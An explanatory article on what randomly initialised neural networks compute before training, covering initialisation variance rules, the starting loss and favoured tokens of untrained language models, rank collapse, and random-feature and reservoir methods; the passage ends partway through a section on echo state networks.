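# Randomly initialised neural networks and what they compute before training

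## What a random initialisation is and what training changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, a computer sets the weights to random values drawn from a fixed probability distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero. This step is called random initialisation, and a network that has only been through this step is called untrained. Training then changes the weights bit by bit until the network does well on some body of data.

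An untrained network already returns an answer when given an image or a sentence, though the answer is usually useless. Researchers use such networks as a baseline for trained ones and as a source of features that take little compute to obtain. Features are quantities that a network computes from its input and that later layers can use. Studying untrained networks also bears on the harder question of how much of a trained network's behaviour comes from its architecture (the fixed plan of layers, connections and operations), how much from its starting weights, and how much from training. A version of this question also arises in AI safety, where some arguments about advanced AI treat a trained system as if it were a mind drawn at random from all possible minds.

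### From input to output

A layer takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. Each unit in the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. The whole layer computes y = a(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the table of weights, b the biases and a the activation function. *A Visual Exploration of Random Neural Networks* (Neylon, 2022) gives the example of one unit with weights 0.4 and 1.0, a bias of −0.3, and the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If both inputs are 1, the total is 1.1 and the unit's output is about 0.75.

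A deep network feeds the output of each layer into the next. The activation function makes depth useful, because two purely linear layers in a row are equivalent to one linear layer. Many networks use the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Neylon also used random networks to make pictures, with a pixel's coordinates as the two inputs and its red, green and blue values as the three outputs. As he widened the range of the random weights from ±0.5 to ±1 in networks with 27 layers of 30 units each, the images showed more and more fine detail. What a random network computes therefore depends on both the distribution its weights are drawn from and its architecture. Under common choices of both, simple functions come up far more often than complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

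A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, consists largely of the same parts. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Attention layers let each position draw on the positions before it, in proportions the layer computes from the text. Feed-forward layers, which are ordinary layers like those above, then work on each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the running list of numbers instead of replacing it, through a shortcut called a residual connection. *SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the update in current models as h ← h + f(Norm(h)), where h is the running list, f is an attention or feed-forward layer, and Norm rescales the numbers to a standard size. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax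 turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### What training does

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log 10, about 2.30.

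Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, write this update as θ ← θ − εg, where θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and ε for the step size. They averaged g over ten examples at a time and compared step sizes after five million updates. Gradient descent on random batches of data is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

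This procedure uses only the training set. Performance on other data is called generalisation, and it can be much worse. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook he had an AI model write, Birchfield (2026) trained a network to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images. Its accuracy was 100% on those 12 and 72.7% on 150 others. The loss on the 150 stopped falling at the 277th of 400 passes through the training data and then rose, while the training loss kept falling.

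In a second toy experiment, Birchfield trained a plain layered network and a convolutional network on shapes near the centre of the image, then tested them on shapes near the corners. Both got every training image right, but on the corner images the plain network scored 73.3% and the convolutional network 100%. The convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image and keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurred, so its answer depends very little on position and it did not have to learn this from training. The task is tiny and was built to show the effect, but it does show that two networks can fit the same data equally well and still perform differently on other images because of their architecture.

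### Why the start is random

If every weight in a network starts at the same value, the units within each layer stay identical throughout training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained why in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), the chapter in which they set out how to compute gradients backwards through a network, layer by layer. Two units in the same layer with the same incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output and receive the same error signal, so their weights change in the same way at every update. A layer of 256 such units can compute only what a single unit could. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with small random weights.

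The effect is easy to reproduce. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares the gradients of 16 units in a layer. The largest difference between any two units was 0.00 with constant starting weights and 0.16 with random ones. Birchfield trained a network with four hidden units on a two-class problem for 3,000 passes. When the weights started at zero, its final accuracy was 50.0%, no better than guessing. When they started at random values, it reached 100.0%.

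The same problem occurs in large models. Yu and colleagues took a language model with 2.5 billion parameters (its weights and other trainable numbers) and doubled the width of some of its layers halfway through training. Filling the new space with copies of existing units preserved the model's output, but the copies received identical gradients and stayed identical. This happened under both optimisers (refinements of gradient descent) that the team analysed, AdamW and Muon. The model ended with a higher loss than when the new units started from random weights.

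A network therefore needs units that differ, and random numbers are a simple way to get them, but not the only one. Yu and colleagues kept the copied weights and made the new units train differently from the originals by clearing the optimiser's stored history of past gradients for the new units only and temporarily raising those units' learning rate. With both changes, copying gave the lowest final loss of the variants they compared. *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start* (2025) proposes a starting scheme with no randomness, which keeps the weights at the same overall scale as the standard random schemes.

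### How large the random weights should be

Scale turns out to matter a good deal, and for ReLU networks a short calculation gives the right value. Take a unit with n inputs, no bias, and weights drawn independently with mean 0 and variance τ². Before the activation function its total is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Squaring z gives terms like w₁²x₁² and cross terms like w₁w₂x₁x₂. The cross terms average out to zero over many draws, because the weights are independent and have mean zero. Writing E for the average, this leaves

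E[z²] = n τ² E[x²].

Now apply the ReLU. Since z is as likely to be positive as negative, with the same spread on each side, removing the negative half removes half of the mean square. One whole layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the signal by ½nτ². The signal keeps its size from layer to layer if that factor is 1, which means

τ² = 2/n.

For a layer with 256 inputs this is a standard deviation of about 0.088.

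Suppose instead that the variance is 1/n, which looks just as natural. The mean square then halves at every layer. It falls to about a thousandth of its original value after 10 layers and to 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵, after 50. A typical activation is by then about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size. Too large a variance is just as bad. With a variance of 1 and 256 inputs, each layer multiplies the mean square by 128, and the numbers soon overflow.

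*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that the rule preserves the mean square of the signal but only roughly preserves its variance, because the outputs of a ReLU have a positive average. The rule also describes the average over many random draws, and individual networks vary around it. *Numerical Stability and Initialization* ran the same ten-layer test in four software libraries. The mean square at the tenth layer was between 0.0006 and 0.00094 with weight variance 1/n, against a predicted 0.00098, and between 0.57 and 1.2 with 2/n.

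In 2010 deep networks had a reputation for training badly from random starts, and Glorot and Bengio wanted to know why. Weights were then usually drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, which gives a variance of only 1/(3n). Glorot and Bengio studied activation functions such as tanh, which are nearly linear around zero and so don't halve the signal's mean square as the ReLU does. With these functions, preserving the signal on the way forward requires a variance of 1/n, and preserving the gradient on the way back requires one over the number of outputs. They proposed a compromise, 2/(inputs + outputs). In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) accounted for the ReLU's factor of ½ and arrived at the 2/n rule.

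In their experiments, a 30-layer image classifier trained when its initial weights had variance 2/n and stalled completely with 1/n. At 22 layers both versions trained, and 2/n only gave a quicker start. On a 14-layer model the final error rates were almost the same, at 33.82% and 33.90%. The 30-layer network finished at 38.56%, worse than the 14-layer model. A good initial scale therefore lets a deep network start learning, but there is little sign here that it leads to a better network at the end.

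The calculation describes the network before its first update. Once SGD has changed the weights, the factor need not stay at 1, which is one reason why very deep networks rely on normalisation and residual connections. Even with these, signals can collapse in deep transformers. Two experiments on "randomly initialised networks" may also study rather different networks, because software libraries often do not use 2/n by default. *Numerical Stability and Initialization* lists 1/n and 1/(3n) among the common defaults. With 1/(3n), and ignoring biases, the mean square in a ReLU network falls to a sixth of its value at every layer.

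### Four things that go by the name "untrained"

In the strict sense, a network is untrained if every weight still has its random starting value. Its architecture and the seed (the number that fixes the computer's random draws) then fully determine its behaviour, and no data has influenced it. In practice, people also use "untrained" for networks that have taken in a lot of information about a task.

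More often, researchers leave the inner layers random and fit either a readout, a final and usually linear layer that turns internal activity into answers, or the embedding at the input. This is a partly random network. Rumelhart and colleagues had already remarked that any number of weights can stay fixed during training, since the error signal still passes back through them. The fitted part can be large. A readout from 1,000 random features to 10 classes has 10,000 weights, and an embedding of 512 numbers for each of 50,000 tokens has 25.6 million.

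Training can also leave every weight at its random value and select which connections to keep. An algorithm uses the loss on real data to decide which ones to remove. This is a form of training even though the weights don't change, because the selection can store information about the task. Each decision to keep or drop a connection is a yes-or-no choice, so a million of them can store up to a million bits.

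Finally, a computer can search over architectures. It tries many wiring plans, scores each one on the task with random weights, and keeps the best. Any single set of weights is arbitrary, so whatever the network encodes about the task is in its wiring.

### What to compare a random network with

Suppose a random image network with a fitted readout gets 80% accuracy on a ten-class problem. We can conclude very little from this score alone. The first comparison is with chance, which is 10% if the classes are equally common, and otherwise the score from always guessing the most common class.

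People more easily forget to compare against the raw input, by fitting the same kind of readout directly to the pixels. If that gives 85%, the random layers have lowered accuracy, and the 80% is due to the readout and an easy dataset. If it gives 60%, the random layers have made something in the image easier to read off. As part of their explanation of slow training, Glorot and Bengio supposed that what the lower layers of a random network compute is not useful for classification. Comparing with a readout on raw pixels can test this claim.

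The next comparison is with the same architecture trained in full on the same data. If that network reaches 95%, training the inner layers added 15 percentage points, and the random network, at 80%, is not a close substitute. Without this comparison, it is easy to overrate the 80%.

All of these comparisons need several seeds. When Birchfield ran one set-up eight times with different seeds on his 12-image task, the scores on new images averaged 62.8%, with a spread of 7.0 points either way.

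## What an untrained language model outputs

In *Pretraining on Unlabeled Data*, a notebook for his textbook on building language models, Raschka sets up a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. While the weights are still random, he gives it the words "Every effort moves you" and has it add ten tokens. It adds "rentingetic wasnم refres RexMeCHicular stren". These are pieces of English words and a stray Arabic letter, with no grammar or topic connecting them.

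The program picked these tokens by greedy decoding, which repeatedly takes the most probable next token and appends it to the text, as Manning, the book's publisher, explains in its summary of an earlier chapter. The only randomness therefore comes from the weights. The other usual method, sampling, draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Here it would produce an equally unrelated string, because an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.

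### The starting loss

The loss before the first update shows how evenly an untrained model spreads probability across its vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If a model gives each of them the same probability, the right token gets 1/50,257, or about 0.002%, and the loss is ln 50,257, or about 10.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

A real untrained model isn't perfectly even, because its logits vary a little. To get the logit of a token, the model multiplies its final list of numbers, h, by that token's row of output weights and adds up the products. In the smallest GPT-2, h has 768 numbers, and the last normalisation step makes their squares sum to 768. The video lecture *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* draws the weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance of a logit is then

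s² = 0.02² × 768 ≈ 0.307,

and a typical logit lies about 0.55 above or below zero.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, work out what this does to the probabilities. If the logits z follow a bell curve, the average of e^z is e^(s²/2), so after the softmax a token v among V tokens gets

p(v) ≈ (1/V) e^(z_v − s²/2).

Now take the negative logarithm and average over many draws of the weights. The logit z_v averages to zero, because the weights know nothing about the text, which leaves

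expected loss ≈ ln V + s²/2.

GPT-2's expected loss before training is about 10.98, of which about 10.82 is the loss from a uniform guess over its vocabulary and about 0.15 comes from the random spread in its outputs. The spread raises the average loss because lowering a probability by a given amount increases the loss more than raising it by the same amount reduces it.

This derivation assumes that the output weights are independent of h. GPT-2 doesn't quite meet this assumption, since it uses the same table to look up a token's embedding and to compute its logit. The residual connections carry the current token's embedding to h, so that token's logit is somewhat higher than the others. In ordinary text a token rarely follows itself, so the loss hardly changes.

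Raschka measured his untrained model's loss on a short story of 5,145 tokens and got 10.988 on the training portion and 10.981 on the rest. His model has a separate output layer, which his software library fills with weights of variance 1/(3n), a common default. That makes s² one third and the expected loss 10.99. The two recipes predict losses too close together for this measurement to distinguish them, but the measured losses are above 10.82 by roughly the predicted amount. The formula also helps find mistakes. A starting loss of 15 in a model like this would mean that the logits have a standard deviation of nearly 3, and probably that someone scaled a layer wrongly.

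With a fixed weight scale of 0.02, the gap between the starting loss and the uniform loss grows with width, reaching 0.41 nats at a width of 2,048. Newer recipes, such as the μP parameterisation, shrink the logits as the network gets wider so that settings tuned on a small model carry over to a large one. In an example from Schaeffer and Koyejo, a model of width 4,096 starts only 0.0031 nats above the uniform loss. If the output layer starts at zero, the model's initial predictions are exactly uniform.

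The starting loss also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, which matters when researchers use an untrained model as a baseline. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested uniform models, which give every token the same probability, on English web text. They measured loss in bits per byte, which many researchers treat as fair to all tokenizers. The score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, although none of the models had learned anything. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, the uniform model scored 22.95% at every vocabulary size. The four option letters either tied or the first one came out ahead, so the scoring software always picked the first option, which is correct for that share of the questions.

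### The token that ranks first

Even when the probabilities are nearly equal, some token has the highest, and greedy decoding picks it. That token may not differ between unrelated inputs. For classifiers, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) proved in *Initial Guessing Bias* that an untrained network can put every input in the same class. Whether it does depends on how the data were prepared and on the architecture, including the activation function, the depth, and the use of max-pooling (layers that keep only the strongest response in a region).

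In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of random tokens to untrained transformer language models and recorded which token had the highest logit at the last position. They then counted how often the most frequent of these tokens occurred. Two of the models were small, with 12 layers and a width of 768, one built like GPT-2 and the other like Meta's LLaMA-2. The third was a larger GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters.

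| Model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 42 | 2.60% | 4.85% | 5.20% |
| Small GPT-2 | 43 | 3.00% | 5.25% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion | 42 | 3.95% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion | 43 | 5.20% | 7.45% | 10.20% |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 42 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 43 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

Li and colleagues report using 10,000 sequences per trial. Their GPT-2 percentages and significance values fit 2,000 better, but the conclusion is the same either way. In 2,000 random draws from a vocabulary of about 50,000, the most common token would be expected to appear two or three times, or roughly 0.1% of the time. In the larger GPT-2 with the longest sequences, a single token ranked first in 10.2% of cases.

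The most frequent token depends on the seed. Li and colleagues kept the embeddings and the output layer the same for every seed, so only the inner layers differed. In the larger GPT-2, seeds 42 and 43 produced different most frequent tokens, and each seed's token stayed the same at all three input lengths. The small GPT-2 was less consistent, and with seed 42 its most frequent token changed with the length of the input. Li and colleagues go on to use such seed-specific patterns to trace a trained model back to its starting weights.

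These percentages measure how often a token *ranks first*, which it can do with a very small probability, although Li and colleagues' abstract describes tokens predicted with probabilities "orders of magnitude larger" than others. For the larger GPT-2, s² is about 0.82, and the highest of 50,257 logits drawn from a bell curve usually lies a little over four standard deviations above the mean. With these values, Schaeffer and Koyejo's formula gives the top token about 30 times the uniform share, or about 0.06%. So if a program sampled from the model, the token that ranks first in a tenth of all sequences would appear about once in 1,600 draws, even on inputs where it ranks first.

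The two findings are therefore compatible, since an untrained model can assign nearly equal probabilities to all tokens and still rank the same token first for many inputs. Multiplying all the logits by 0.01 would make the probabilities practically equal without changing their ranking. Similarly, a μP model's loss could be within 0.01 nats of ln V even if greedy decoding selects one token far more often than any other. The ranking disappears only if the output layer is initialised to zero.

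### Why different inputs give the same answer

The output weights alone do not favour any token across all inputs, because their rows are random, similar in length and nearly at right angles to each other. But if h points in much the same direction whatever the input, the token whose row lies closest to that direction will keep ranking first. Li and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly initialised models. They averaged h over 2,000 random sequences and found the token whose row aligned most strongly with that average. In 76% of the models, it was the token that ranked first most often.

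Removing parts of the network showed where the shared direction comes from. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. After 12 layers, the average similarity between the final states of unrelated sequences was 0.46 in the full model. With only the feed-forward layers it was 0.25, and with only the attention layers it was 0.0001, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the feed-forward layers create the effect, and attention strengthens it once it exists.

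The cause in the feed-forward layers is an activation function that treats positive and negative numbers differently. Take a ReLU layer and two unrelated inputs. The total in each unit, before the activation function, is positive for about half of all inputs, and the totals for the two inputs are independent. After the ReLU no output is negative, so both lists now consist of zeros and positive numbers and can't be at right angles on average. The amount follows from two averages. If z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), and the average of its square is ½. The expected similarity is therefore

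(1/√(2π))² ÷ ½ = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

A second layer of the same kind receives inputs that are already similar and raises their similarity to 0.49. Li and colleagues prove that the similarity keeps rising towards 1 as layers are added. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the similarity stays at 0 at any depth.

GPT-2 instead uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU. Very close to zero, GELU is almost a straight line, and a straight line doesn't make unrelated inputs more similar. Normalisation gives the numbers entering the GELU a spread of about 0.55, wide enough for the bend in the curve to matter. Without it, the spread would be only 0.011. Residual connections counteract this effect by preserving the differences between inputs, so similarity rises more slowly in a real transformer than in a bare stack of ReLU layers.

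Attention comes in through averaging. At the start of training its weights are small, every earlier position gets nearly the same share, and the output is close to a plain average over the sequence so far. If the feed-forward layers have already given all positions something in common, the average keeps that common part, while the parts peculiar to each token largely cancel out. For one ReLU layer followed by a plain average over T positions, Li and colleagues derive an expected similarity between two unrelated sequences of

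T / (T + π − 1).

This is 0.98 for T = 128, compared with 0.49 if the second layer is another ReLU layer. It also explains why the favourite token in the GPT-2 rows of the table comes first more often as the input gets longer. Attention can't start the process by itself, because averages of unrelated random numbers in two sequences are still unrelated.

### The exception in the table

The LLaMA-2 rows are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' statement that the preference is robust across architectures. In 10,000 draws from LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, the most common token would come up four or five times by chance, and in the experiment it came up six to nine times. The best of the six trials is clearly significant, but three only just pass the usual 5% threshold. The top token also changes with every sequence length, and longer sequences don't make it more frequent. In the small GPT-2,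 the effect is at least thirty times as strong in every setting.

Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is the design of the feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, a unit's average output over random inputs is positive, and unrelated sequences share these positive averages. LLaMA-2 uses gated units (SwiGLU), each of which computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes only the first through an asymmetric curve, and multiplies the two. The second sum is negative as often as it is positive, so the product averages about zero and unrelated inputs gain little in common. However, the small LLaMA-2 also normalises differently and has its own output layer, and the paper doesn't vary these differences one at a time.

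If the gating is responsible, the strong preference would be specific to GPT-2 and its relatives. That would seriously weaken the general claim, since Llama, Qwen, Mistral and many other current model families use gated layers. The trend with size is also poorly supported, because it rests on two GPT-2 models and the table includes no large LLaMA-2. The mechanism itself seems sound where its conditions hold, and it fits Francazi and colleagues' finding that the choice of activation function helps determine whether an untrained classifier favours one class.

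### Order, chaos and rank collapse

An older line of research starts with two nearly identical inputs, rather than unrelated ones, and follows the difference between them from layer to layer. If the random weights are small, the difference shrinks until the network gives practically the same output for both, which researchers call the ordered phase. If the weights are large, the difference grows until the two outputs are almost unrelated, which is the chaotic phase. The same growth produced the finer detail in Neylon's pictures at larger weights. The ordered phase is also an extreme case of the simplicity of random functions, since a constant function is about as simple as a function can be.

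A layer with n inputs and weight variance τ² multiplies the mean square of a small difference by

n τ² × (average squared slope of the activation function).

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else. With no biases and a weight variance below 1/n, small differences shrink at each layer towards zero. Above 1/n, the weights stretch small differences by more than the flat ends of the curve compress them. A variance of 1/n is also the value that preserves the size of the signal in such networks.

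Both phases make gradient descent difficult. Deep in the ordered phase, the output barely responds to the input or to the early weights, so the gradients that reach the early layers are close to zero. Deep in the chaotic phase, the gradients are enormous, and a tiny change in the weights changes the output drastically. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) review this work in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* and note that random networks are easiest to train near the boundary between the phases.

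Transformers can also lose information through attention, which mixes the positions of a sequence. If attention keeps averaging them, every position ends up with nearly the same list of numbers. In a table of these lists with one row per token, the rows become nearly multiples of one another, so the table approaches rank one, and the process is therefore called rank collapse. Li and colleagues measured it in random attention layers, and their approximate formula for the average similarity within a sequence of T tokens after L layers is 1 − (1 − 1/T)/L². With 16 tokens and 12 layers, the similarity is already above 0.99. In a complete transformer, the feed-forward layers also change the speed of the collapse, and residual connections slow it down.

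Rank collapse is a contraction within a sequence, distinct from the contraction between sequences that produces the favourite token. A network could in principle have one without the other. For example, ten documents might each shrink to a single point, with the ten points far apart.

The averaging depends on attention weights that are nearly equal. If the random weights are large, the attention scores are large too, and the softmax gives almost all the attention to one or two positions. The layer then copies a few arbitrary tokens instead of averaging over many. This is called entropy collapse, because entropy measures how evenly the attention is spread.

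### Where trained and untrained models end up

Song and colleagues compared trained and untrained models using two quantities, which they computed for every document at every layer. They used 96 long documents, split equally among books, scientific papers and government reports. At each layer, each token in a document has a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions, so a document is a cloud of points.

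Their first quantity, document distinguishability, compares the position of the cloud with its size:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²).

Here δ is the vector from the average point of the other documents to the average point of this one. C is the covariance matrix of the cloud, which describes how far the points spread in each direction, and "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If u is large, a single token is enough to identify the document it came from.

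The second quantity, document dimension, is

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C².

d_C measures the effective number of directions in which the cloud extends. If the points vary equally in k directions and in no others, d_C is k. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, d_C is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

Because δ is a difference between averages, anything that all documents have in common cancels out. The direction that Li and colleagues found is shared by all documents, so it would not appear on the map. Song and colleagues instead measured whether documents stay apart from one another and whether the tokens within each document do.

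As a document passes through a network, its two values, u and d_C, trace a path on the map, with one point per layer. Song and colleagues made 156 untrained runs by replacing the weights in the inner blocks of trained models with random numbers, at scales from 0.005 to 1. In 58 runs, most of the points from the later layers lay in a "collapse" region, with large u and small d_C, where the tokens of a document have nearly merged, much as in rank collapse. In another 90, most lay in a "noise" region, with small u and large d_C, where the tokens scatter in many directions and documents are hard to tell apart. The other 8 runs ended up mainly between the two regions. These proportions mean little, since they depend on which scales the team chose to try. Small weights mostly led to collapse and large ones to noise. In runs that randomised only the weight matrices, the switch came at a scale between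 0.014 and 0.04, a range that includes the usual default of 0.02.

The networks in these runs were only partly random, because they kept the trained input embeddings and final normalisation. Trained embeddings contain a good deal of information about which words occur in similar contexts, so documents on different topics are already somewhat separate when they enter the first random layer. The comparison isolates the effect of training the inner blocks, but doesn't show how a network with random embeddings would behave.

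The eight trained models came from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite. They had between 28 and 48 blocks and widths from 1,536 to 5,120, and four institutions had trained them on different data. Their paths entered the area between collapse and noise after about a tenth of the layers and stayed there. The typical end point had u of about 1.1 and d_C of about 117, so the tokens of a document varied in over a hundred directions while the document remained recognisable. This agreement is partly built in, because Song and colleagues drew the region's borders around the places where trained models were more common than untrained runs. The choice of borders does not explain why the eight end points were so close together, however. They typically lay within a factor of about 1.2 of their common centre, while groups of random runs with the same scheme and scale but different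 architectures were spread out by factors of about 2 to 24.

Some random runs passed through the central region, so to distinguish passing through from staying, Song and colleagues also modelled how the paths move from one layer to the next. Near the centre, the paths of the random runs moved apart by about 2% per layer and tended to continue in the same direction. In the trained models, the paths drew together by about 1% per layer, and the previous step had no detectable influence on the next one. This pull towards the centre is so weak that about two thirds of an initial difference would remain after 40 layers.

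Song and colleagues examined only one network that was untrained in the strict sense, the initial version of Pythia-1.4B, a language model whose developers published its weights at many stages of training. Before the first update, 89% of its points from the later layers were in the central region. By step 256 almost none were, and by step 512 the great majority were back. A network's position on the map alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it has been trained. Song and colleagues still count the initial network as drifting, because its path was still heading in nearly the same direction from each layer to the next and would presumably have left the region if the network had been deeper.

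## Random layers with a trained readout

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing described computing machines made of simple units wired together at random. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, think he was probably the first person to consider such machines. Each unit has a state of 0 or 1 and takes its two inputs from randomly chosen units. At every tick of a central clock, a unit goes to 0 if both its inputs were 1, and otherwise to 1. Turing called such a network an unorganised machine, and thought the cortex of an infant was one.

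To make the machine trainable, Turing put a switchable device on every connection. The device either inverts the signal or sends a constant 1, which disables the connection. Turing had no algorithm for choosing the settings, but he stated that a large enough machine of this kind could do any required job. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that this is false for the machines as he defined them, because they can't compute XOR ("one or the other, but not both"). A unit with both connections on receives two inverted signals and outputs 1 if either original signal was 1, which is OR. With one connection on, it copies the signal, and with none on, it outputs 0. No combination of these operations produces XOR. Putting two devices in series on each connection solves the problem, because two inversions restore the signal.

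In Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, fixed random connections lead from a grid of sensors to a layer of "association" units, and training adjusts only the weights from those units to the output. Earlier theorists had studied how a network with many random connections can still perform reliably, and Rosenblatt (1958) took up the same question. He used random connections because he held that connections in the brain become increasingly random beyond the area that maps the visual field.

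### XOR with two random units

XOR also shows what a random layer adds to a linear readout. Suppose a readout on the raw inputs computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and answers "yes" above some threshold. Its scores for (0,1) and (1,0) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do its scores for (0,0) and (1,1). To compute XOR, the first two scores would have to be above the threshold and the other two below it, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

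Now put two ReLU units with arbitrary weights in front of the readout:

h₁ = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.2)

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

A readout that adds the two units and compares the sum with 0.6 gets all four cases right.

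A random unit doesn't always help. If its weights and bias are all positive, the ReLU changes nothing on these inputs, and the unit is linear. Without biases, and with weights as likely to be negative as positive, a unit is useful only if its two weights have opposite signs, which happens half the time. One useful unit is enough if the readout also receives x₁ and x₂. With ten random units, the chance of having none that are useful is 1 in 1,024.

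### Random cosines and kernels

For larger problems, Rahimi and Recht worked out what a big random layer computes in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007). They started from kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the N training examples:

f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + c_N k(x_N, x).

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = e^(−|x−y|²/2). Training uses a table of kernel values for all pairs of examples, and Rahimi and Recht noted that training on half a million examples might take days on the most powerful workstation.

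They replaced the table with a random layer. Draw D random vectors ω, and let each one define two units, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). (A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn.) For two inputs x and y, multiply the matching outputs and add:

cos(ω·x) cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·y) = cos(ω·(x − y)).

The result depends only on the difference between the inputs. A classical theorem by Bochner supplies the link to kernels. If a valid kernel is continuous, depends only on x − y and equals 1 when x = y, then it is the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over some probability distribution of ω. For the Gaussian kernel, that distribution is the standard bell curve. A finite layer therefore estimates the kernel by a sample average:

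k(x, y) ≈ (1/D) × [cos(ω₁·(x − y)) + … + cos(ω_D·(x − y))].

The typical error of such an average shrinks as 1/√D. Since every term lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error of ε or more by 2e^(−Dε²/2). With 1,000 random vectors, the probability of an error of 0.1 or more for a given pair is at most about 1.3%. The same guarantee for an error of 0.05 requires 4,000 vectors. To cover all pairs in a bounded region simultaneously, the number of vectors must grow roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

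The remaining step is a linear regression on 2D features. On Adult, a dataset of 32,000 examples, 500 random vectors gave 14.9% error after 9 seconds, while an exact kernel method took 7 minutes and got 15.1%. On Forest Cover, which has 522,000 examples, random cosines had 11.6% error even with 5,000 vectors, while the exact method got 2.2% but took 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht's second kind of random feature, which records the cell a point falls into on a randomly shifted grid, reached 2.2% in 25 minutes. They attribute the difference to the task, where memorising local detail helps. The distribution of the random features therefore matters a good deal, even though the features are not fitted to the data.

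ReLU units can replace the cosines. Sun and Gilbert (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that methods using random ReLU features can learn any reasonable target given enough units and data. In their experiments, these features performed about as well as random cosines and generally required less computation. From 2006, Guang-Bin Huang and colleagues promoted a random hidden layer with a least-squares readout under the name "extreme learning machine". Critics objected that this was a new name for an idea already present in work from the 1980s, and Huang replied that there were subtle differences.

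A feature can also be the output of an entire untrained network. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of 3,072 random networks with one output each, matching the number of values in a CIFAR-10 colour image. For every nonlinear architecture they tried, this classifier did better than one fitted to the raw pixels. A classifier fitted to a random linear projection of the pixels didn't, so the gain came from the nonlinearity rather than the readout.

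### Random networks with memory

A network that processes sequences such as speech, prices or sensor readings needs some memory of earlier inputs. Recurrent networks get it by feeding their state back in at every step, but training them by gradient descent was slow and took a lot of skill. In 2001, Wolfgang Maass and Herbert Jaeger independently proposed leaving the recurrent part random and fitting only a readout (Lukosevicius and Jaeger, 2009). The random part is called the reservoir. Maass's liquid state machine uses spiking neurons, while Jaeger's echo state network uses ordinary units.

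In an echo state network, the reservoir's state x at time t follows from the new input u and the previous state:

x̃_t = tanh(W_in u_t + W x_{t−1})

x_t = (1 − α) x_{t−1} + α x̃_t.

W_in and W hold random weights that never change. The leakage rate α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the new state replaces the old one entirely, and small values make the reservoir respond slowly.

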